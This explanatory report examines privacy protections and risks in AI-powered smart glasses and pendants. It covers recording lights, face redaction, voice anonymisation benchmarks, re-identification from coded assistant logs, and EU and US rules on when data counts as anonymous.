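On 12 November 2026, *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) announced protections for glasses that Google developed with Samsung and two eyewear brands. Bystanders consulted by Google were afraid of secret filming, and the remedy they most wanted was a signal that the glasses were recording. The table combines details from Pogorelec and KSL.

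| Safeguard | Stated design | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Recording light | Turns on for photos and videos that the wearer saves. Sensors block the camera if someone covers or tampers with the light. | Some bystanders can't see the light or don't know what it means |
| Face redaction | Hides bystanders' faces before Gemini processes a picture | Doesn't apply to saved photos and videos |
| Data limits | Google doesn't use pictures from Gemini requests for training or advertising, or keep them in the Gemini history | The wearer has to trust Google to follow its policy |
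| Terms of use | Wearers agree not to record people without permission or in sensitive places. Google may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks the terms. | Google has to find out first |

Meta's glasses also disable the camera when someone covers the light, so the main difference is face redaction. Redaction helps when a wearer asks about a menu and has no need to send Google the faces at the next table. It does much less to prevent covert filming, because a wearer who wants a stranger's face can take a photo.

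Pogorelec treats the tamper detection, the face redaction and the microphones' focus on the wearer's voice as design intentions, and advises readers to test all three before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. Stinson (2026), in *Google's Smart Glasses Could Fix A Major Privacy Issue For The Public*, writes more confidently that bystanders can "rest assured". That confidence is premature because the glasses aren't on sale and nobody outside Google has measured how many faces the redaction misses.

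Such a test should use single pictures, because a wearer's question may involve only one, and tracking can't correct a miss without neighbouring frames. If Google's detector matched EgoBlur's 93.8%, about one face in 16 would still reach Gemini. A fast detector might do worse. MediaPipe, which Google designed to run quickly on phones, found only 53.3% of faces in EgoBlur's colour test, although that was in 2023 and Google may use something much better now.

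### What wearers and bystanders want

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 525 people in China about camera glasses, 232 as current or potential wearers and 293 as bystanders. Respondents considered scenarios that varied the place, from public to sensitive, and whether the wearer and bystander knew each other. Bystanders wanted more control over data sharing, and more opportunity to consent before recording, than wearers were willing to give. The gap was widest in sensitive places, where 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would do something to protect themselves. These are intentions in imagined situations, so they probably overstate how many people would confront a wearer.

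The team then asked 20 people, a mix of researchers and experienced users, to rate twelve protective technologies. Each approach had a cost:

- A signal that bystanders are sure to notice also interrupts the conversation.
- A gesture or badge that means "don't record me" gives bystanders control, but they have to do the work of protecting themselves.
- Automatic blurring or blocking requires no effort, but it takes the decision away from the people involved.
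- A system that holds wearers responsible for recordings needs to verify who people are, so they have to give up some privacy to use it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that no single method suits every place. They suggest simple signals in public, some form of negotiation in semi-public places such as offices, and automatic protection in sensitive ones. This fits their survey, in which the setting strongly affected what people would accept, but they haven't tested the combination on working glasses.

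The recording light is at the simple end of this range. The bystanders Google consulted asked for a sign of recording, but a sign doesn't give them a way to refuse. Juston Payne, a senior director at Google, told CNN, KSL's source, that an alert can be "weirdly disempowering" because the person alerted may not know what to do next. For example, a worker may not want to challenge their boss, and someone alone with a stranger may not feel safe objecting.

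Google is also researching ways to send phone alerts when glasses are nearby and to restrict the camera in certain locations. Location restrictions could provide the automatic protection that Wang and colleagues recommend for sensitive places. But Payne points out that a wearer might get around these restrictions by putting the phone in airplane mode, and the glasses would have to use location data to enforce them.

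## Continuous listening and voice anonymisation

Wearable assistants turn speech into text that is easy to store and search. A device can start recording by mistake, and even rare mistakes add up over a year of daily wear. Software can replace a speaker's voice with an artificial one. In a 2024 contest, the most protective system left an attacker little better than guessing who was speaking, but it also removed most of the emotion from the speech. Attackers have improved since then, and replacing the voice doesn't hide the speaker's words or phrasing.

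### From sound to summary

In a device with a wake word, speech can pass through five stages:

1. A rolling buffer holds the last few seconds of sound and constantly overwrites them, so the device doesn't lose the start of a request.
2. A wake-word detector scores how closely the sound matches the phrase. If the score passes a threshold, the device starts recording or sending.
3. A speech recogniser turns the recording into words.
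4. The app or server saves the words as a transcript, sometimes with a label for each speaker.
5. A language model condenses the transcript into a summary or a list of reminders.

A pendant that records continuously doesn't need the second stage, so everything it picks up can reach the recogniser.

Transcripts take up far less space than sound recordings. An hour of uncompressed sound, at 16,000 two-byte measurements per second, takes up about 115 megabytes. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute produces a transcript of 9,000 words, or about 50 kilobytes. A company could store about 2,000 hours of conversation as text in the space of one hour of sound, and search all of it for a name or an illness.

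### How false activations add up

Lowering the detector's threshold catches more quiet or mumbled requests, but it also lets through more words that only resemble the wake phrase. *LeakyPick* (2020) tested dictionary words on an Amazon Echo Dot smart speaker and found that some that sounded like the wake phrase activated it. The study counted every word that triggered the device's own detector, because that was enough to send sound to Amazon's servers. A second check on the server can cancel the request, but only after the sound has left the home.

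Some wake words cause more accidental triggers than others. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) reports how often smart speakers were triggered by accident during long recordings of speech, with 99 triggers for "Alexa", 77 for "Computer", 57 for "Amazon" and 43 for "Echo". These totals compare the words under laboratory conditions and don't give an hourly rate for glasses, which pick up live conversation at close range.

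The table therefore uses assumed rates. It also assumes that someone wears the device for 12 hours a day and that each false activation records ten seconds.

| Assumed rate of false activations | Recordings per year | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 hours | 44 | 7 minutes |
| One in 10 hours | 438 | 73 minutes |
| One an hour | 4,380 | 12 hours |

At the lowest rate, a wearer might never notice the unintended recordings, but seven million wearers would produce about 300 million of them a year, many with bystanders' voices.

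### The October 2026 complaint about Meta's glasses

In October 2026, an owner of Ray-Ban Meta glasses wrote on Reddit that three pairs had recorded ordinary conversations without the phrase "Hey Meta". The recordings and transcripts appeared in the owner's app, even though the setting that lets the assistant respond without the phrase was off. The owner said the problem began after a software update. *Big surprise* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that several other owners described similar activations, but the publication it appeared in hadn't reproduced the behaviour and saw no evidence that it was widespread.

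Meta replied that the issue "has been resolved" but didn't give a cause. TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026) reports that Meta's support staff had advised the owner to disable microphone and camera permissions, among other steps. The owner objected that this would disable the glasses' main functions.

On 19 October, a Californian who had worn the glasses daily sued Meta in federal court. He alleges that they recorded private conversations without the wake phrase and that the recordings now appear in his account's voice log. He says he wore the glasses during sensitive discussions with family, doctors and banks. Levine (2026), in *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit*, reports that the case, *Subia v. Meta Platforms*, relies on California's wiretapping law and seeks $5,000 per violation. The claims are unproven. By late November,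 Meta had not responded in court and no judge had certified a class.

The proposed class consists of people who bought the glasses. They can at least look through their own logs, but the people they were talking to have none to check.

### What the voice reveals and what the words reveal

*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists what a voice can reveal about a person: identity, age, gender, health, personality, ethnic and geographical background, and social status. It doesn't report how accurately most of these traits can be inferred, but it does report results for emotion. On recordings of ten actors, software recognised an average of 71% of the examples of each of four emotions, compared with 25% for guessing. Everyday emotions are probably harder to recognise than acted ones.

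Replacing the voice doesn't protect the words, which can reveal the same facts directly, along with others that the voice doesn't carry. Someone who says "my insulin is in the fridge" discloses a health condition even if their voice is replaced. A conversation may also contain names, addresses and plans, including those of people who aren't present.

### How software replaces a voice

Voice anonymisation tries to keep the words and change the speaker. One of the standard systems that Tomashenko and colleagues describe works in three steps:

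1. It splits the speech into content (which speech sounds occur, in what order), pitch, and a list of 512 numbers that describes the speaker's voice.
2. It compares this list with those of other people, finds the 200 least similar, and averages a random 100 of them to create an artificial speaker.
3. It generates new speech from the original content and pitch and the artificial speaker's numbers.

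The split is imperfect because the content still carries traces of the speaker's pronunciation, and the pitch follows the speaker's own habits. Some systems therefore replace each piece of content with the nearest item from a limited set, which discards fine detail. Others randomly raise or lower the pitch of each speech sound. The most drastic approach keeps only the words, by transcribing the speech and having a text-to-speech program read it out.

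### The equal error rate

Researchers test a method by giving an attacker pairs of recordings and asking whether both come from the same person. The attacker's software gives each pair a similarity score and accepts those above a threshold. A high threshold misses many true matches, while a low one accepts many false ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold *θ* where the two are the same:

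EER = P(false match at *θ*) = P(missed match at *θ*)

A higher equal error rate means better privacy, and 50% means the attacker is guessing. The 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge, a contest for voice anonymisation systems, used 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs. At an equal error rate of 20%, an attacker would find about 800 of the true matches but also accept about 4,100 false ones. A real attacker could choose a different threshold, so the equal error rate works well for comparing systems but doesn't measure the risk to a particular speaker.

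### Results from the 2024 challenge

Thirteen teams submitted 36 systems. The organisers tested each one against an adaptive attacker trained on speech that the same system had anonymised. They also measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a speech recogniser gets wrong, misses or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

| System | Equal error rate | Word error rate | Emotion recognised |
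|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 4.6% | 1.85% | 71% |
| Voice conversion with added emotion features | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| Random mix of voice conversion and text-to-speech | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| Transcription and text-to-speech | 49.5% | 3.75% | 30.6% |

Hiding the speaker's identity reduced word accuracy only a little but removed much of the emotion. In emotion recognition, the text-to-speech system scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, and software recognised almost none of its sad speech as sad. Losing the emotion is an advantage for someone dictating a shopping list, because a company can infer less about them. The organisers wanted to preserve emotion for uses such as call centres, which analyse how callers feel.

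Another system appeared to do better, with an equal error rate of 40.4% and emotion recognition of 60.8%. But its team hadn't anonymised the attacker's training data as the rules required, which may have weakened the attacker and inflated the privacy score. Averages also hid differences between groups. One system scored 37% for men and 24% for women, so it protected women much less.

### Stronger attackers in 2026

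For the next contest, the organisers trained the attacker on about 9,000 hours of speech with converted voices before adapting it to each system. Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, give results for the baseline systems that competitors had to beat:

| Baseline | Equal error rate | Word error rate | Emotion recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 3.9% | 1.8% | 71.1% |
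| Shifted voice resonances | 4.7% | 10.0% | 53.5% |
| Audio-token language model | 14.3% | 5.9% | 42.8% |
| Phonetic transcript with artificial speaker | 16.9% | 4.3% | 35.2% |
| Content from a limited set | 21.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% |

The system that shifts the voice's resonances (the frequencies that the throat and mouth amplify) gives almost no protection. The best baseline scored 34% in 2024. Its score has since fallen, partly because the attacker is stronger, although the new test also compares men's voices with women's.

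A second set of baselines, for French, Spanish, English and German, suggests how much pitch and rhythm reveal about a speaker. One version copied the speaker's pitch, loudness and timing in altered form, and had an average equal error rate of 11.8%. Another estimated all three from the transcript instead, and averaged 40.5%. This second version had a word error rate of 22%, compared with 5.7% for the original speech. It also protected speakers far less well in English, where its equal error rate was 22.7%, than in the other three languages, where the rate was above 45%.

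### Anonymising speech as someone talks

A wearable assistant that answers immediately can't wait for a complete recording. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LiveAnon*, describe a system that converts speech as it arrives, with a delay of 340 or 500 milliseconds. It uses a three-second sample of another person's voice as the model for the new one. The researchers tested the same system against four attackers:

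| Version of the test | Attacker trained on original speech | Attacker trained on anonymised speech |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 48.75% | 32.28% |
| 2026 | 26.08% | 17.99% |

The last figure shows that a well-prepared attacker can still tell many of the speakers apart, although the first makes them look almost anonymous. Under the 2024 test, LiveAnon still did better against an adaptive attacker than the other live systems compared, the best of which scored 21.83%. LiveAnon's word error rate was about 4.3%.

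A half-second delay would be awkward in a phone call but may be acceptable in a request to an assistant. Hardware is a bigger obstacle for glasses, because Kim and colleagues measured the speed on a powerful desktop graphics card. If glasses had to send the original voice to a server for anonymisation, whoever ran the server could record it first.

### Identifying a speaker from a transcript

Changing a person's voice doesn't change their favourite words, habitual sentence structures or recurring topics. Garg, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization*, tested this with 1,753 speakers, using phone calls between strangers. They gave every utterance a new random voice, transcribed it, and used a model that recognises authors by their language to compare transcripts from different calls.

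The next table gives equal error rates, so lower figures mean a more successful attack. Each side of the comparison uses the listed number of utterances.

| What the attacker uses | 5 utterances | 10 utterances | 15 utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 39.6% | 32.5% | 28.2% |
| Sound only, trained on original speech | 37.1% | 28.5% | 22.8% |
| Sound and text, trained on original speech | 37.2% | 28.0% | 22.6% |
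| Sound only, trained on anonymised speech | 15.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% |

The attacker achieved the text results even though the speech recogniser got about one word in five wrong. The team found similar results when they controlled for the topic of the call, so the attacker wasn't just matching people who discussed the same thing.

Garg and colleagues emphasise that adding text to sound cut the error rate by more than 15% with five utterances, in a comparison that used a simple average of the sound. Their best sound-only attacker did about as well without any text. Text matters most when an attacker has nothing else, for instance when a company has deleted the recordings and kept the transcripts.

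More speech made every attack more accurate, and their error rates were still falling at 15 utterances. A pendant could collect that many in a few minutes. Tests of voice anonymisation on single utterances therefore probably overstate how well it protects someone who wears a recorder all day.

### What text redaction achieves

Text redaction finds names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details in a transcript and replaces them with labels. "Ellen starts chemotherapy at St Mary's on Tuesday" becomes "[Name] starts chemotherapy at [hospital] on [day]". A stranger can no longer look Ellen up, but a colleague who knows she is ill may still recognise her.

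Redaction leaves most of the speaker's vocabulary and sentence structure in place, so an attacker could still use them to compare writing styles. Garg and colleagues didn't test redacted transcripts, and some of their attacker's success may have depended on names. Rewriting the text with a language model would disguise the style better, but the result would no longer be an exact record of what people said.

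Speech also causes errors that written text doesn't. If the recogniser turns an unusual surname into two ordinary words, the redaction software may not identify them as a name. If the company keeps the audio, it also has to mute the name at exactly the right moment in the recording.

### Bystanders' speech

Bystanders depend on the manufacturer and the wearer to keep their speech out of a recording. One option for smart glasses is a directional microphone system, which combines several microphones to favour sound from the wearer's mouth. If two microphones are 14 centimetres apart, sound from the side reaches one up to 0.4 milliseconds before the other. The wearer's mouth stays in the same place relative to the glasses, so software can correct for the known delays in the wearer's voice and add the signals together. This makes the wearer's voice louder, while voices from elsewhere partly cancel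 out. Some bystander speech is still recorded, especially in a room with echoes or when someone speaks close to the wearer.

Wearer-only filtering requires the device to store a voiceprint of its wearer. The filter compares each stretch of speech with the voiceprint and discards speech that doesn't match. Like any voice comparison, it involves a trade-off between losing the wearer's speech and keeping other people's. With an equal error rate of 5%, it would remove one in 20 of the wearer's sentences and keep one in 20 of everyone else's. If a dinner guest spoke 200 sentences, the filter would keep about ten.

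Neither method suits a pendant whose purpose is to summarise conversations, because the summary needs both sides. Such a device depends on consent instead. The wearer can ask at the start of a meeting, but a pendant like the Bee records all day, and new people keep coming within range. By the time someone objects, the pendant has probably already recorded them, and they have to trust the wearer to mute it.

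It is also unsettled whether privacy law adequately covers bystanders. A separate case about video from Meta's glasses raises this question because lawyers have proposed a class of people recorded without their knowledge, according to Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*.

### Speech in motion-sensor readings

An app denied access to the microphone can sometimes still pick up speech, because sound makes objects vibrate and motion sensors can register the vibration. In *Gyrophone* (2014), Michalevsky, Boneh and Nakibly used a phone's rotation sensor, which apps could read without permission. Their software recognised 65% of spoken digits from one known speaker, compared with 9% for guessing, and did much worse with unfamiliar speakers.

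The sensor's sampling rate limits what an attacker can recover. At 200 readings per second, it can directly capture vibrations only up to 100 hertz, which is below the pitch of most voices. Faster vibrations appear in the readings in distorted form, which may be enough to tell ten spoken digits apart but is poorly suited to transcribing a conversation.

The speech in *Gyrophone* also came from a loudspeaker. In *Speechless* (2018), Anand and Saxena later found that a loudspeaker affects a phone's motion sensors mainly through a shared surface such as a table, and that airborne speech has little effect. This makes bystanders hard to overhear with motion sensors. A headset, however, presses against its wearer's face, which moves and vibrates during speech. In *Face-Mic* (2021), Shi and colleagues used headset motion sensors to infer the wearer's gender and identity and to recognise simple spoken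 content.

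## When behavioural data counts as anonymous

Replacing names with codes doesn't make behavioural data anonymous for a company that can still connect the codes to people. But under EU law, the same data can be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone in it, as the EU's highest court confirmed in September 2025. US state laws put more weight on what a company promises. A month of logs from a wearable assistant would probably fail both tests if anyone could download them, because a combination of details can identify one person even when each detail fits thousands of people.

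### The European test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. Under Recital 26, part of the law's explanatory preamble, a person is identifiable if the holder of the data or anyone else is reasonably likely to use available means to identify them, considering the cost, the time and the available technology. Data can count as anonymous even if the likelihood of identification isn't zero, but that likelihood has to be insignificant in practice.

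A person can be identified without their name. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, defines identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) give the example of an advertising company that receives only codes derived from the settings of people's devices. The company has identified these people because it uses the codes to follow them between websites and choose their adverts. By the same reasoning, a headset app has identified a returning player if it recognises their movements and shows them different prices.

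In 2014, the EDPB's predecessor divided the problem into three risks in its Opinion 05/2014:

- **Singling out:** someone can isolate one person's records.
- **Linkability:** someone can connect two records about the same person, within a dataset or across datasets.
- **Inference:** someone can deduce a fact about a person from other facts, with significant probability.

Under the opinion, if a company kept its original detailed records and gave away a copy without names, the copy was still personal data.

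### EDPS v SRB

The Court of Justice took a more flexible view in *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. Each comment had a random 33-character code. The SRB sent some comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which had no access to the names behind the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

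According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), coded data need not be treated as personal "in all cases and for every person", because the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the Single Resolution Board (SRB) still had to tell commenters that it would share their coded comments with Deloitte, because that duty applies when an organisation collects data, and the SRB could identify the commenters at that point. A manufacturer that plans to share coded logs with a university would therefore have to tell wearers, even if the university could never identify them.

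According to Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, a recipient can treat coded data as anonymous only if it cannot undo the coding and the coding actually prevents identification, including by cross-checking with other data. Stalla-Bourdillon criticises the Court for considering only the intended recipient, and not someone who steals the data from it.

*When data relate to us*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, concludes from the same ruling that pseudonymised data is still personal data. That is correct for whoever holds the key, but the Court rejected it as a general rule.

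### New guidance and the Digital Omnibus

The EDPB's draft guidelines, adopted in July 2026, will replace the 2014 opinion once final, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). They turn the three risks into tests called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data is anonymous if it passes all three and needs further analysis if it fails any. A company can assess each likely holder of the data separately or, more cautiously, ignore differences between holders.

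Several of the details matter for wearables:

- A contractor who labels pictures on a manufacturer's instructions has to treat them as personal data if the manufacturer can identify the wearer. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) calls this striking, because it considers Deloitte to have been such a contractor and the Court didn't address the point.
- A dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it, so a low average identification rate is not enough.
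- An attack counts even if it identifies only one person, provided the attacker can tell when it has worked.
- If a recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who can identify people, the data is personal for the recipient too.
- Anonymous data can become personal again as technology improves. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identification.

The European Commission tried to make the GDPR's definition of personal data depend on who holds the information. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would have added that information isn't necessarily personal for one organisation just because another can identify the person. Member states rejected this. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that their negotiating position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition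 and adds rules on pseudonymisation. A Council of the EU paper describes a proposed Article 29a that would move part of Recital 26 into the binding text and require an EDPB opinion on pseudonymisation.

The European Parliament still has no agreed position. *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026) reports that Marina Kaljurand, one of the members drafting that position, opposes changing the definition. In December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that divisions within the largest political group had paused the Parliament's talks. The existing definition will therefore probably survive. Keeping it would leave *EDPS v SRB* in place, because the Court was interpreting a definition essentially identical to the GDPR's.

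### US state laws

California's Consumer Privacy Act treats data as de-identified if nobody can reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer or link it to one. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep it that way, publicly promise not to re-identify it, and bind recipients by contract. Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act has similar requirements, and several other states have followed this model. These state laws therefore require a contract, whereas the EDPB accepts contracts only as a supplement to technical protection, because the parties can change or ignore them.

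Virginia's definition also excludes data that someone can reasonably link to a person's device, so logs filed under a device ID would not qualify. Coded logs remain personal data there, but the wearer can lose the right to see or delete them if the company keeps the key separately, under controls that prevent it from using the key.

Biometric rules vary in whether they cover movement, gaze and voice:

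| Law | Voice | Movement | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Voiceprints | Not listed, apart from scans of hand or face geometry | Only scans of the iris or retina |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Recordings that could yield a voiceprint | Gait patterns that contain identifying information | Not named, but the definition includes behavioural characteristics |
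| Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act | Voiceprints | Not named; the definition covers "biological" patterns | Iris and retina patterns |

California's and Virginia's definitions also depend on purpose. Data meets California's definition only if the company uses it, or intends to use it, to establish identity, and Virginia's only if the company uses it to identify a specific person. Head movement collected only to draw the picture in a headset may therefore fall outside both, even though the same readings could identify the wearer. The Illinois law lets individuals sue, but it probably doesn't cover head movement. Hand tracking is less clear, because software that measures the joints of a hand arguably scans its geometry. The GDPR explicitly includes behavioural characteristics in its definition of biometric data, if they allow or confirm unique identification.

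### A month of coded logs

Suppose a manufacturer gives a research group a month of assistant logs, with each wearer's name replaced by a code. One wearer's record has 600 entries, about 20 a day. Each contains the time, the approximate location, a transcript of the request and the assistant's answer.

The code makes it easy to single out a wearer, because it links all 600 entries. A longer record is less likely to match anyone else's. Perhaps hundreds of wearers ask for bus times in a certain suburb at 6 a.m., but only one of them also asks about choir practice on Tuesdays and the opening hours of a particular vet.

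Linking the record to a name requires a second source. If the wearer asked how to spell a restaurant's name and then posted a review of the restaurant, the place and time could connect the code to a public profile. A few such matches would make coincidence unlikely. If the group also received sound or headset telemetry, it could compare the wearer's voice or movement with other recordings.

The logs also allow inferences about the wearer. The EDPB gives a similar example of 24-hour location tracks without names. A person probably lives in the building where they spend every night and works in the one where they spend office hours. An assistant's log could also show that the wearer asks for directions to a dialysis clinic three times a week.

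The EDPB distinguishes inferences like these from general knowledge. A bank that learns from old loan records which kinds of borrower tend to default can apply the pattern to a new applicant, but this doesn't make the old records personal data about the applicant. One way to tell them apart is to remove a person's data and see whether the inference still works. Differential privacy is based on a similar comparison.

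Giving each wearer a new code every day would limit each record to one day, but the same home district and turns of phrase could link the records again. The codes also don't protect other people in the transcripts. For example, a request to "text Marta that the test was positive" discloses something about Marta.

### How weak signals combine

The fewer people share a fact, the more identifying information it carries. If a fact is true of a fraction *p* of the population, learning it provides log₂(1/*p*) bits. Because 2^20 is 1,048,576, 20 bits narrow a million people down to about one on average. With 20 bits, someone other than the wearer will still often match by chance. The wearer will be the only match 99% of the time with about 27 bits.

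When signals are independent, their bits add up. The table shows four signals from the logs in a city of a million people. All the shares are assumptions.

| Signal | Share of the city | People left if independent | Share of remaining people if correlated | People left if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home district | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| Work district | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
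| Requests before 6 a.m. | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| Requests in Polish | 1 in 10 | 1 | 1 in 4 | 25 |

Each signal alone matches at least 10,000 people, but together the signals provide 19.9 bits of identifying information and match about one person. In the correlated case, many people work near home and Polish speakers tend to live in the same district. Part of each new signal therefore repeats what the attacker already knows, and the total falls to 15.3 bits.

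In general, two signals *A* and *B* together provide the bits in *A* plus the bits *B* provides among people who already match *A*. Correlation between the signals reduces the total when averaged over everyone, but it can increase the total for an unusual person. If only one resident in 1,000 of the home district works in the wearer's work district, the work district provides 10 bits instead of 6.6.

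One more source of data, such as the body measurements in headset telemetry, could single out the wearer from the 25 candidates, but an attacker would need the candidates' measurements to compare with the wearer's. Even a unique record does not identify a person unless somebody knows whom it describes.

### From phone locations to behaviour over time

The best-known measurement of this effect is *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), in which de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues analysed 15 months of mobile-phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave locations by the hour and the nearest antenna. Four random points were enough to single out 95% of the people. Making the data coarser helped little because uniqueness fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so halving uniqueness would require data about 1,000 times as coarse.

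Including more people in a dataset doesn't do much to protect their anonymity either. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye estimated in 2021 that four points would still be enough to single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million.

Both studies measured uniqueness using test points from the dataset itself. Creţu, Monti and colleagues came closer to a real attack in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* (2022). Their model correctly identified 52% of more than 40,000 people from patterns of contact in phone records, and still identified 24% after 20 weeks. An assistant that handles messages and calls would record similar patterns, so old logs could help identify people in new ones.

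### Open release and controlled access

Some researchers conclude that nobody can safely release rich behavioural data as anonymous. They rely partly on Narayanan and Shmatikov's *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), which the EDPB cites in its discussion of linkage. It examined film ratings from about 500,000 Netflix subscribers. Eight ratings with approximate dates could single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Modest noise therefore protects long records poorly. Released data also cannot be recalled, so a method invented ten years later can expose the people in it.

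Others argue that the risk depends on who holds the data and under what controls. A researcher who can analyse logs only on a locked server, without the key or any outside data, is much less likely to identify a wearer than someone with a copy at home. Stalla-Bourdillon accepts this contextual approach but warns against reducing it to subjective judgement, and recommends the "motivated intruder" test used by the UK's privacy regulator. The test is whether a determined outsider could identify someone, so it covers thieves as well as intended recipients.

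For public datasets, the two positions lead to nearly the same answer, because anyone might download the data, including data brokers, journalists and former partners, and the publisher cannot control their copies. The positions differ mainly on restricted datasets. There the contextual position is more convincing, provided that the controls are technical and somebody tests them, because a restricted copy carries less risk than a public download.

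For open research data, this means publishing statistics or other outputs that pass the three tests, instead of complete recordings. Removing the usernames from the public Beat Saber recordings would not make them anonymous. Researchers could still use such recordings, because the GDPR permits research on personal data with a legal basis and safeguards. The EDPB has drafted separate guidance on this, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. With fewer open datasets, however, published results would be harder to check.

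With controlled access, the original holder can keep the recordings on its own server, let approved researchers run their analysis there, and check the results before releasing them. The data may then be anonymous for the researchers while remaining personal data for the holder, which still has all its duties under the GDPR.

Controls can also fail, so in another of the EDPB's examples, a research institute with strong security still assumes that its table of patients' diagnoses might leak. It concludes that a stranger would be unlikely to identify anyone, because linking a diagnosis to a patient requires knowing that the patient is in the table. Leaked assistant logs would be easier to trace to a person, because a transcript may mention the wearer's street, employer or children. A stranger could search from those details without already knowing whose data the logs contain.

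## Processing data on the device, in protected servers and in aggregate

A wearable assistant can often answer a question without sending everything it records. It can send less detail, run a model on the glasses or phone, or use a server designed so that its operator can't read the data. Current glasses are too small to run large models, so the largest companies have built protected servers. Meta announced in September 2026 that it was extending its system to its glasses, but Google had not done the same by November. To train models without collecting recordings, a company can combine model updates from many devices, though the updates can still leak information unless noise is added. None of these methods stops a wearer from recording someone who objects.

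### Sending less detail

Data minimisation means collecting and sending only what a task needs. An assistant that guides a cook through a recipe could work from any of four kinds of data:

| Data sent | What the assistant loses | What the data still exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw video | Nothing | Faces, letters on the counter, the layout of the home |
| Frames cropped to the pan and hands | Anything outside the crop, such as a pot boiling over | The wearer's hands, and labels on nearby packets |
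| Object labels, such as "pan, onion, salt" | Colour, texture and quantity | What the household eats, drinks and takes as medicine, and when |
| A text description, such as "added salt at 18:04" | Any detail that the description omits or gets wrong | The wearer's habits, in a form that is easy to search |

Whether the assistant needs a picture depends on the question. It can use a note of earlier steps to tell a cook whether the salt has gone in, but it needs a picture to judge whether the onions are brown. Similarly, it can't tell someone repairing a bicycle whether a thread is worn from the label "bolt" alone. A device could therefore send text by default and add one cropped picture when a question requires it. VisionClaw, the experimental assistant described earlier, sends about 3,600 pictures an hour, while a cook might ask only ten questions that need one.

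Minimising the data sent to a server also requires more processing on the device. To crop a frame to a pan, for example, the software first has to find the pan. If it picks the wrong object, the server can't recover the part of the image that was cropped out.

Meta is testing prototype glasses with a "super-sensing" mode that could take a photo every few seconds and sample sound throughout the day, according to The News International's *Meta is testing AI smart glasses that remember your day* (2026). At one photo every five seconds, they would take 8,640 photos in 12 hours. Meta says it won't store the raw footage, which is a different kind of minimisation, but the information extracted from it could still go into AI training.

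UploadVR reports that the plan was to leave the recording light off in this mode, because the wearer couldn't view the pictures and the system wouldn't keep them after processing. That reasoning doesn't account for data derived from the pictures. If the system deletes a photo but saves a note that the wearer met a particular colleague at a clinic, the colleague gets no warning from the light and loses much of the benefit of deletion.

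### What glasses can process themselves

On-device processing keeps recordings away from the company's servers. It suits small jobs such as detecting a wake word or a head gesture, but a model that can discuss a scene needs more power and memory.

Ten of the twelve pairs of smart glasses that Yuan and colleagues compared have a published battery capacity. Nine hold between 160 and 272 milliamp-hours, and the tenth, the INMO Air3, holds 660. At a typical 3.8 volts, a 250 milliamp-hour battery stores about 0.95 watt-hours. A processor drawing one watt would empty it in under an hour, even if the camera, radio and speakers used no power.

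Nearly all of that power would turn into heat beside the wearer's temple, and a thin frame has little surface to release it. Orion, Meta's prototype augmented reality glasses, has about a tenth of the power that a smartphone's chips use, according to TechInsights' *Meta Innovates in Data Processing for AR Glasses* (2026). Orion therefore comes with a separate wireless computing unit.

Memory is another limit. A model with eight billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes, which would fit in the 32 to 128 gigabytes of storage on the ten pairs. But to write an answer, a standard language model has to read all its weights from working memory for each word or part of a word. At ten a second, it would move 40 gigabytes every second, which would quickly drain a battery this small. A model a tenth of the size would move a tenth as much data, but it would usually be less capable.

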